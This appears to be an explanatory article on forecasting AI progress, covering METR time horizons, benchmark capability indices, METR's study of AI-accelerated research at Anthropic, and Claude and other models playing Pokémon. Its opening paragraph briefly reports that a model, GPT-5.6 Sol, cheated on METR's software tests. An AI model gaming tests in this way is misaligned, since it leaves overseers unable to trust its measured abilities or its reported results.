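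Part of the gap comes from the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage still leaves it below 6 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 reaches down to 5 hours, so that model alone does not establish that horizons have passed the adjusted ceiling, but later models also suggest that they have. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how its cheating runs are counted. METR does not trust either number, but even the lower one is about twice the adjusted ceiling.

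Only one fitted curve failed. Growth could still level off later, and the version with two technologies allowed for rapid progress until mid-2026. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their result also illustrates METR's objection to fitting sigmoids at all. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential whatever its ceiling, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously, as adding one model would have done here.

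### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR's series covers mostly software tasks and relatively few models. A capability index uses the scores that already exist on many benchmarks and estimates one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

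where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Models that took more than one benchmark make it possible to place models that took different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose models A and B both take an easy test with a slope of 1, scoring 50% and 90%. By the formula, B is 2.2 units ahead of A. Models B and C both take a hard test with a slope of 2, scoring 20% and 50%, which puts C 0.7 units ahead of B. So C is 2.9 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance and the scores are not perfectly consistent, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scores determine only differences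 between models, so Ho and colleagues set the zero point and the unit using WinoGrande, an older common-sense test.

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The index of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, even though the fitting procedure doesn't use release dates. Ho and colleagues extend this trend to forecast an index of around 4.4 by October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what has been driving the growth.

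One number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models do better than the index predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Different testers also used different scaffolds for some of the scores. The index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model fails them and scores near zero don't show how hard a test is.

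### Two-step forecasts

Forecasters can use an index to predict a benchmark score in two steps. They first predict the index from the date, using every model on record, and then predict the score from the index. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) applies this method to agent benchmarks.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3, the formula of Ho and colleagues predicts a score of about 26% for a model with an index of 2.65. If the index grows by 0.55 a year, the predicted score rises to 65% after one year, when the index is 3.20, and 90% after two, when it is 3.75. Extending the first year's gain of 39 points would instead predict 104% after two years. The two-step method always predicts a score between 0% and 100%, and it still works for a new benchmark that only a few agents have attempted, provided their scores are enough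 to estimate its difficulty.

The forecast can go wrong at either step, though. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone means the one-year forecast ranges from 57% to 72%. The second step assumes that future models will have the same mix of strengths as past ones, and Ho and colleagues warn that this needs checking before forecasting an individual benchmark. For example, a company that trains its models heavily on code can raise their coding scores faster than their index.

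The second step can also lead to a time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's measurements, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest, and obtained

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of almost exactly 3 hours. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 index units, so index growth of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

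Because the formula is exponential, long horizons are very sensitive to small changes in the index. A difference of 0.1 in the index changes the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting their rounded index of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. The method can't support a forecast more precise than "several months of work".

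Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated and rescaled version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Naam, about five points on it have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, about two months after Opus 4.6, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly converted the jump in the index to 2.86 doublings, which would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87.

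METR later tested an early version of the model and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so this result does not clearly refute the 87-hour estimate. Still, an agent with an 87-hour horizon should succeed at a 16-hour task about 85% of the time if the slope of its success curve is 0.7, so the measurement gives some reason to think that the conversion overestimated the horizon. Anyone who now uses an index to estimate horizons of 30 hours or more is extrapolating beyond the range that METR's tasks could have tested.

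### What could change the pace

All these methods assume that whatever drove past progress will continue. One driver is compute, the processing power used to train models, which has grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons have grown at a similar rate over the long run, doubling every 7 months, or 3.3-fold a year. Companies cannot increase compute this fast indefinitely. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach trillions of dollars after 2030. How long they can continue depends partly on what customers pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He left open whether Anthropic, which accounted for much of the increase, could keep growing so fast as it got larger.

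A slowdown could also come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Companies began to spend much more on it at about the same time as time horizons started growing faster. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 unit of compute and the rest of training takes 99. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 100 to 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. The early increases add little to the total, but further ones add much more once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of it. If the early increases caused the speed-up, the doubling time should drift back towards 7 months.

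Such a return to the slower rate would lower even the 13-month forecast in the example above. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months for six months and then grew at the slower rate for seven, the forecast would fall from 41 hours to 26. The gains made before the slowdown would remain, however. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about 11 times longer than after two years of doubling every 7 months.

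AI could instead speed up its own development. If better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers build better models sooner, growth might outpace any fixed exponential. Whether it does depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish or for new chips to arrive. Outsiders had little evidence on this until METR looked inside an AI company.

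### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, and METR estimated that the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that progress had sped up about twofold compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

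METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess, though very uncertain, was that AI accounted for around 80% of it, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the contributions simply add, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by doing research alone. Staff who answered informal polls believed that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

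Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are less sure about the role of AI. Naam reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute and accepted that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam also notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. If so, its index could rise faster than the best score in the industry, and multiplying an industry-wide trend by 1.9 would exaggerate progress.

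METR listed its own doubts, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow or understated. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

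Readers cannot check much of the evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything from the report, and METR was free to say that it had done so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public case therefore rests heavily on the index. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. His reasons are reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement, and METR's researchers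 disagreed about some of the data.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier published because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training finished between July and October. With only the released models, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

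After the report appeared, several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for automated AI research earlier. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction but asked whether forecasts should depend so much on the exact points on one graph when the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public and plots it by release date, so the public trend leaves out unreleased models. A constant delay between the end of training and release would shift the trend line without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and a delay of three months, the best internal model would have a horizon about 60% longer than the best public one. But if the delay grew from three months to six over a year, the public would see only nine months of progress that year, and a true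 doubling time of 4.3 months would look like 5.7. If a company then released its backlog all at once, it would seem to have made a sudden leap. The public series is still the better one to extend when forecasting what customers will be able to use by a certain date. It is a poor guide to when a company's own research will speed up, because the company can use its new models before they are released.

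## Pokémon as a long task: what successive Claude models did

A time horizon averages over hundreds of tasks, whereas *Pokémon Red* is a single task that takes a person about 26 hours. Since February 2025, Hershey has livestreamed successive Claude models attempting the game. His stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, is a rare public record of where each model got stuck and for how long. No Claude model finished the game until May 2026, fifteen months after the stream began, and the one that did was only modestly better than the model before it.

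### Why a children's game tests agents

Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude copes with work that lasts a very long time. The player in *Red* crosses a region of towns and caves, wins eight badges from opponents called gym leaders, finds a way through a last cave called Victory Road and then beats five opponents in a row. Few of the decisions are hard, but there are thousands of them and many depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, left behind a set of gold teeth in a park called the Safari Zone. The player has to trade the teeth for Strength, the ability to push boulders, and nobody gets through Victory Road without pushing boulders. Claude went back for them more than 100,000 steps later. (A step is one turn of the agent's loop and can include several button presses.)

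A run this long also depends on how well the agent keeps notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models' notes after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 note files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as the exact stretch of a wall it had confirmed was solid.

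Players can also recover from mistakes. After losing a battle, they return to an earlier healing station and carry on, so an agent rarely fails outright. Instead, it gets stuck, because most obstacles can't be skipped. Persistence therefore helps a lot. In 2014 more than a million Twitch viewers played *Red* together by typing conflicting commands into a chat box, and they finished in a little over 16 days. But a persistent player still needs some sense of direction. Julian Bradshaw, who has followed Claude's runs closely, first wrote that random button presses had beaten the game, then withdrew the claim because people had intervened in those attempts.

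Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) takes the 26-hour figure from a website that collects players' times. Some readers doubted that it describes an average person. One of them had got stuck in the first room as a child, because leaving requires standing on the carpet and pressing down. Claude 3.0 Sonnet also never got out of the first house. Bradshaw accepted that the figure is biased towards people who play a lot of games. METR's task times have a similar bias, since they also come from skilled people who finished the tasks.

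### Three badges, and no further

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to make real progress. In the test Anthropic published in February 2025, it beat three gym leaders. That took about 35,000 steps, which Bradshaw estimated at roughly 140 hours. This is more than five times as long as a person needs to finish the whole game.

The public runs went worse. On the second, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels. It walked in loops, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. The run ended at 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. On the third run, it got out of Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to a healing station outside. One public run had only three badges after more than 200,000 steps.

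Bradshaw thought Claude fought battles well enough but had a poor memory and poor "executive function", by which he meant the ability to keep several goals in mind and change them when circumstances change. Claude could train its Pokémon or move forward, but could not do both at once as a child would.

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it praised the notes the model kept while playing, but Hershey told a reporter that the model had got no further than 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't either, though they reached the same point faster. The models got stuck in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that send the player sliding, and at the fourth gym, Erika's, which stands behind a tree that the player has to cut down.

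### Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reach the last cave

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got past both. It spent about 8,000 steps circling Erika's gym and at times tried to cut through the roof. Then it gave up and went to the hideout. It returned more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost immediately.

The fullest account of what came next is *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), which Bradshaw published and a friend of his mostly wrote. Opus 4.5 entered Silph Co., an office tower, after about 29,000 steps and needed another 50,000 to get out. The key it was looking for lay on the ground in an out-of-the-way corner. Claude treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them, so it searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks. On one trip it picked up the key for no apparent reason.

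The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, took only 8,000 steps. The Cinnabar Mansion took 112,000, spread over months. Switches there open and close barriers, and Claude could not work out which switch did what. It also wrote its wrong conclusions into its notes and then relied on them. By the time it was stuck in Victory Road, it had used about 230,000 steps, roughly 70% of them in Silph Co. and the mansion.

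Victory Road requires the player to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and Opus 4.5 didn't recognise the switches. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey started the game again. The new model reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but didn't recognise the switches either. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Each later puzzle had more tiles to try, and Claude spent months in Victory Road, where it began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

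### Opus 4.7 finishes *Red*, and Fable finishes *FireRed*

Opus 4.7 recognised the switches. It got through Victory Road, needed a couple of attempts at the last five opponents, and finished the game in May 2026 after about 325 hours of play, 12.5 times the human figure. By contrast, when agents succeed at METR's software tasks, they are typically several times faster than people.

In June Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone. It took just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for a person. *FireRed* has clearer graphics than *Red*, and its designers made the carpet in the first room stick out so that players would find the exit. The apparent sixfold improvement on Opus 4.7 in a month may therefore partly reflect an easier game. There is also much less evidence about this run. Anthropic showed only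 short, edited videos, so nobody outside the company can see where Fable got stuck. The blogger qingze points out in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that the company also didn't give the number of steps or attempts.

qingze then wrote a small scaffold that fitted Anthropic's description and let Fable play a Chinese translation of *FireRed*. Fable won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65. That makes Anthropic's claim more believable, but the places that held up earlier models for weeks all come later in the game.

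| Model | Furthest point | Steps or time | Where it lost most time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 badges | about 35,000 steps | Mt. Moon |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 badges | over 54,000 steps | Rocket Hideout, Erika's gym |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 badges, Victory Road | about 230,000 steps | Silph Co., Cinnabar Mansion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 badges, Victory Road | about 30,000 steps to get there, then months | Boulder switches |
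| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished *Red* | about 325 hours | Spread over several places |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finished *FireRed* | just over 50 hours | Not public |

### How finishing or not finishing hides progress

Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road and Opus 4.6 needed 30,000. This is the largest measured improvement in the series, but recording only whether each model finished the game would have hidden it, because both stopped at the same puzzles. Opus 4.7 did finish, with a smaller improvement. Bradshaw and his friend write that it is smarter than the two models before it, but not by a big leap, and that its run was not better than Opus 4.6's in every respect. *On getting unstuck* likewise finds no breakthrough. Claude got steadily better at several things until it was just good enough to get past the last obstacles.

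Steady improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must pass eight obstacles in a row to finish a game, and it passes each with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is p⁸, which is 17% when p is 0.8, 43% when p is 0.9, and 66% when p is 0.95. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the agent less than a fifth better at each obstacle but almost four times as likely to finish.

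Real obstacles differ in difficulty, so the chance of finishing is the product of eight different probabilities, and a single low one makes the product low. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of passing each of seven obstacles but only a 0.05 chance at the eighth, which depends on recognising a small detail on the screen. It finishes 2.4% of the time. If its developer raises the other seven probabilities to 0.99, it still finishes only 4.7% of the time. If the eighth then rises to 0.8, it finishes 75% of the time. Opus 4.6 was roughly in the second case and Opus 4.7 in the third. To predict when an agent will reach such a milestone, a forecaster therefore needs to know which skill is weakest and how fast it is improving, because the average rate of improvement can be quite misleading.

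The example simplifies in two ways that matter for Claude. First, the obstacles were not independent. Claude models missed the tree at Erika's gym, the key in Silph Co. and the switches in Victory Road because they had trouble seeing or noticing things, so a model with better vision does better at several obstacles.

Second, the chance of passing depends on how long the run lasts. If an agent has the same small chance of passing at every step and needs 50,000 steps on average, it will pass within 50,000 steps 63% of the time and within 100,000 steps 86% of the time. Opus 4.5 got through Silph Co. because Hershey let it keep trying for weeks, but it had only two weeks in Victory Road before its successor replaced it. Anthropic's release dates therefore affected how far each model got. More time would not have been enough in every case. Opus 4.6 had months, and an agent that stops treating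 the switch as a possible solution no longer has the same chance at every step.

Steps per obstacle are more informative than a yes or no, but still an imperfect measure. A viewer who commented on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* noted that Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in one step than earlier models (Hershey had changed the scaffold). The viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 progressed more slowly than Opus 4.6 when measured in button presses. The step count for an obstacle also depends on which steps are included, because the game lets players do some tasks in a different order, and Opus 4.7 often entered one dungeon, left for another and came back.

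### What Opus 4.7 did better

Bradshaw and his friend give most of the credit to Opus 4.7's vision. The model saw the switches without the zoom tool Hershey had just added. It could read the arrows on the sliding tiles after zooming in, and it noticed opponents on screen early enough to walk around them, which no earlier Claude had managed.

Another viewer disputed that vision was what held Opus 4.6 back. This viewer said that Opus 4.6 noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes guessed it was a switch, but more often took it for an item or decoration and ignored it. It once wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped with the next puzzles, but later deleted the note while tidying its files. The viewer concluded that it lacked a memory for images and the ability to reason about what a strange tile in a boulder puzzle is likely to be for. The record of Opus 4.7 gives this some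 support. Better vision was probably necessary to solve the puzzles, but it was not enough. On one puzzle, Opus 4.7 took nearly a day to push a boulder to the left, although its notes and saved screenshots both placed the switch there.

Opus 4.7 also kept better notes. It recorded how it had solved the boulder puzzles and could repeat the solutions quickly. After narrowly losing to the final opponent, it bought medicine before the next attempt and remembered to use it. Earlier models had been poor at preparing for anything more than a few minutes ahead.

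Opus 4.7 also quickly detected when something wasn't working, but as a result it often left places it could have finished. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it travelled elsewhere to learn a move that lights up caves. The move was useless because the scaffold already marked the walkable tiles. Opus 4.7 would have done better to keep trying in the tunnel, although that kind of persistence had trapped earlier models.

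### Luck and single runs

Opus 4.7 may have been lucky as well. The move Dig lets the player leave a cave at once, and leaving Victory Road resets its puzzles. Viewers had watched earlier Claudes get confused, use Dig to leave, and lose their progress. Opus 4.7 couldn't do this because none of its Pokémon could learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer considered this lucky. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, since Opus 4.7 could repeat its solutions from its notes.

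Opus 4.7's victory is a single run, which is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. An agent that finishes only 5% of its games would still finish its first attempt one time in twenty, so the victory gives good grounds for rejecting only success rates below 5%. A single failure is equally weak evidence that a model would always fail. A second run would help, but full games are long and expensive. There is better evidence that Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in their play over thousands of steps, because viewers could compare how the two models handled the same rooms. However, this comparison relies mostly on those viewers' impressions.

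### Memorised walkthroughs

*Red* is nearly thirty years old, and the many online guides to it are in the training data of every language model trained on the web. Claude often refers to details it learned in training, such as the rough location of a dungeon's exit or the next event in the plot. Bradshaw and his friend say that the models learned little about how to solve individual puzzles, where the runs stalled, and they still consider ability the main cause of progress. Details learned in training can also mislead the models. In later Pokémon games, healing stations have red roofs and shops have blue ones, but in one town in the version Claude plays, every roof is blue, and each new model at first mistakes the healing station for a shop.

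qingze's logs show how far this knowledge reaches. The instructions told Fable not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon games and to trust only the screen and its own notes. At step 78 it nevertheless wrote down a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game first mentioned the parcel 141 steps later. Fable also used the English names of towns and characters throughout, though the screen showed only Chinese ones. It had worked from screenshots alone, as Anthropic said, but it already knew the story and roughly where to go.

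To estimate how much that knowledge helps, qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, gave Fable the same scaffold and a fan-made game from January 2026 for which it could hardly have read a guide. In 2,000 steps, Fable got through about 40 to 60 minutes' worth of human play, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours' worth in *FireRed*. It described itself as "blocked" 905 times, up from 264, and wrote 80% more text per step. It took notes about as often as before and won a rematch against an opponent who had beaten it. Its main weakness was navigation. It walked past a healing station at step 456 and was still guessing where one might be at step 1,968.

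The roughly threefold gap is probably too large for memory alone to explain. The fan-made game opens in a maze much harder than the first town of *FireRed*, as qingze acknowledges, and each game got only one run. In an earlier trial on *Pokémon Crystal*, which has plenty of guides, Fable failed three times to get along one of the first roads, so unfamiliarity can't explain every failure. For a cleaner test, qingze plans to rearrange the map of *FireRed* and leave the rest of the game alone, so that remembered routes would lead the model the wrong way.

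Later Claude models may also have learned from earlier models' runs. When Opus 4.7 won, one reader asked whether Anthropic had trained it on the game. Another replied that the company would have done that long before if it had wanted to, and that the improvement looked gradual. The suspicion is stronger with Fable. Some people who studied the published videos thought earlier runs might have been in its training data, although the clips are too short to tell. qingze found Fable's memory of *FireRed* far more exact than that of a small open model, which mixed up the starting creatures of two games, but larger models generally remember more. Anthropic need not have done this deliberately, because every public run leaves behind commentary and write-ups that describe where the switches are and what they look like, and these may end up in the next model's training data.

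## How much the scaffold contributes to the result

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game before any Claude model did. It completed *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, in May 2025, when no Claude model had won more than three badges. Most of that lead came from the scaffold. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who ran Gemini's attempt, gave Gemini much more help than Claude had, and he kept adding to it during the run.

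### What a scaffold can supply

Each kind of help does some of the work the model would otherwise have to do, so a run does not fully test whether the model can do that work itself.

| Help | What it does | Ability it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the game's memory | States the player's position, health and team exactly | Reading the screen |
| Labels on tiles | Mark where the player can walk | Seeing obstacles |
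| Map of explored tiles | Records where the agent has been | Spatial memory |
| Pathfinding | Turns a destination into button presses | Planning a route |
| Helper models | Take over a puzzle or battle, with instructions written for it | Working out how to approach the problem |
| Critic model | Reviews recent play and points out loops | Noticing that one is stuck |
| Hints | Give the developer's own advice | Planning ahead |
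| Long-term notes | Keep information that no longer fits in the model's input | Remembering |

Some of these tools remove a difficulty entirely. A pathfinding program always finds the shortest route on a complete map, so the model only has to choose where to go. Notes leave much more to the model, because an agent can fill them with mistakes, as Opus 4.5 did in the Cinnabar Mansion. Hershey let Claude 3.7 Sonnet create as many note files as it wanted, but this freedom usually hurt it, and he considered the single file he later gave Opus 4 much better.

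A tool can also help an agent in ways its developer didn't intend. Gemini's map showed which areas Gemini had not yet explored, and it headed towards them. After winning, Gemini kept playing, went back into Mt. Moon and got lost. One follower of the run suspected this was because the map no longer had unexplored areas to lead it towards the exit. If so, the map had been guiding Gemini as well as recording where it had been.

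### The runs of Gemini, o3 and GPT-5

Several other models finished Pokémon games before Claude did. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) list some of these runs in *The PokeAgent Challenge* and argue that they are not meaningfully comparable. The table adds Claude Opus 4, which did not finish, and gives the average time per action for runs where both the total time and the number of actions are available.

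| Model | Game | Help | Actions | Hours | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | Extensive, growing during the run | about 106,500 | 816 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | Extensive | 36,801 | 406 | 40 |
| o3 | *Red* | Extensive | about 18,000 | 388 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | | 6,470 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | | | 173 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | *Red*, 3 badges | Basic | about 54,000 | about 380 | 25 |

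Gemini's second run took about a third as many actions and half as many hours as its first. It used both a newer version of the model and a more developed scaffold, and the first run had begun before much of the scaffold's help existed. Nobody ran the new version in the old scaffold, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Information from training also played a part, since Gemini could recall that the way out of one city is behind a tree on the east side, while only later Claude models could.

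The size of o3's lead over Gemini depends on the unit. o3 used half as many actions as Gemini's second run but finished only 18 hours sooner. The scaffold determines what counts as one action. A walk of 20 squares is 20 actions if the agent presses one button at a time, four if it can queue five presses, and one if it names a destination and a pathfinder chooses the route. GPT-5's 6,470 steps, compared with o3's 18,000, may therefore be a big improvement or may partly reflect a different way of counting.

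Hours are also a flawed measure, because they depend on how long the model thinks and how fast the company's servers run, as well as on how well the agent plays. They also depend on whether the game pauses while the model thinks, as it does in many scaffolds but not in the PokéAgent Challenge. In that challenge, the team that finished in the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time, and the winner used 1,608 steps.

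*SpeedrunBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by counting game frames, the pictures the console draws, at about 60 a second. The frame count doesn't depend on how a scaffold groups button presses. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge in *Blue* in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. But the frame count still depends on the whole agent, so a better scaffold lowers it just as a better model does.

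The later Gemini runs are the most informative, because Gemini kept finishing as Zhang weakened the scaffold. In about March 2026 it finished *Blue* without the map, the data on walkable tiles or the ready-made helpers for paths and boulder puzzles. It then had roughly the same help as Claude, though it could still write its own Python programs to find routes. These wins with less and less help are hard to explain except by better models, whichever unit of time is used. GPT models have also needed less help over time. GPT-5.5 needed extensive help to finish *FireRed*, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished it from screenshots alone.

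### How Claude's scaffold changed

Hershey gave Claude less help than Zhang first gave Gemini, but he changed the scaffold fairly often. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that stores screenshots. The stored screenshots helped slightly. In the town of blue roofs, Opus 4.7 mistook the healing station for a shop. It later came across the real shop and used a screenshot to work out which building it had missed.

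Hershey also allowed longer sequences of button presses in one step, including repeated presses of the button that advances conversations and menus. Escaping from a wild Pokémon then took fewer steps, so random battles in Victory Road used less of the model's context window. One viewer thought this change mattered more than the zoom tool, which Opus 4.7 hardly used at the critical points.

Other changes made the game harder. Hershey removed Critic Claude from the scaffold, a second copy of Claude that regularly reviewed the main agent's play and tried to keep it from getting stuck. Hershey also removed hints about what was on the screen, more general advice, and limits on button presses and note files that were meant to prevent mistakes.

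A trend line through the Claude runs therefore combines two series of changes. In a simple model,

log(steps to a given point) = model effect + scaffold effect + luck.

When five models each play once, each in its own scaffold, every result combines the effects of the model, the scaffold and luck, and no statistical method can separate them. Suppose Opus 4.6 averaged two button presses per step and Opus 4.7 averaged four. If both needed 60,000 presses to reach Victory Road, a chart of steps would show a drop from 30,000 to 15,000 even though both models played equally well.

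Hershey added help where the last model got stuck, which can make the next model look like a breakthrough, and removed help that models no longer needed, which hides some of their progress. The net error could therefore go in either direction. Running the old models in the new scaffold would resolve much of this uncertainty, but a full game takes weeks or months.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

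The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 AI conference NeurIPS, uses a much shorter task. Agents play *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader, a route with 15 checkpoints that takes an average player 1 hour 22 minutes. Karten and colleagues describe each system along five dimensions: how it represents the game state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gives the agent, and any extra training of the model. They can then change the model while keeping the scaffold, or change the scaffold while keeping the model.

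The first comparison put five leading models in one scaffold, which had pathfinding and separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles, self-criticism and checking objectives. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. GPT-5.2 was slower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The model clearly matters even with this much help. However, Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest with the same setup. Comparisons between livestreams usually rest on one run each, so luck alone could produce differences of that size.

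For the second comparison, Karten and colleagues changed the scaffold. Without one, leading models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Agents in general coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did better, but lost track of what they had already achieved. The same models could finish the route in the specialised scaffold.

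Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the route, and the fastest show how much time further engineering can save. The best system that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes, nearly an hour less than the organisers' fastest model and close to the average player's time. The winning team, Heatz, took 40 minutes. They had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. Most of the playing skill was in those networks, so the result is weak evidence of how well a language model plays.

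Karten and colleagues call a scaffold a prerequisite for any progress, which was true of the models they tested. Newer models need far less scaffolding, as the *FireRed* runs from screenshots show. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten the card game *Slay the Spire* through Codex.

Scaffolds have had smaller effects on software benchmarks. When METR changed its testing software, for example, most of its results barely changed. A likely reason is that programming already takes place in text, so a model that can type commands and read the replies has most of what it needs. How much the scaffold contributes in Pokémon is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes in METR's series.

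### ARC-AGI-3 with and without extra help

The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games published by the non-profit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many ordinary people take, and ordinary people can solve all the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

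The official tests originally ran every company's models in the same minimal scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

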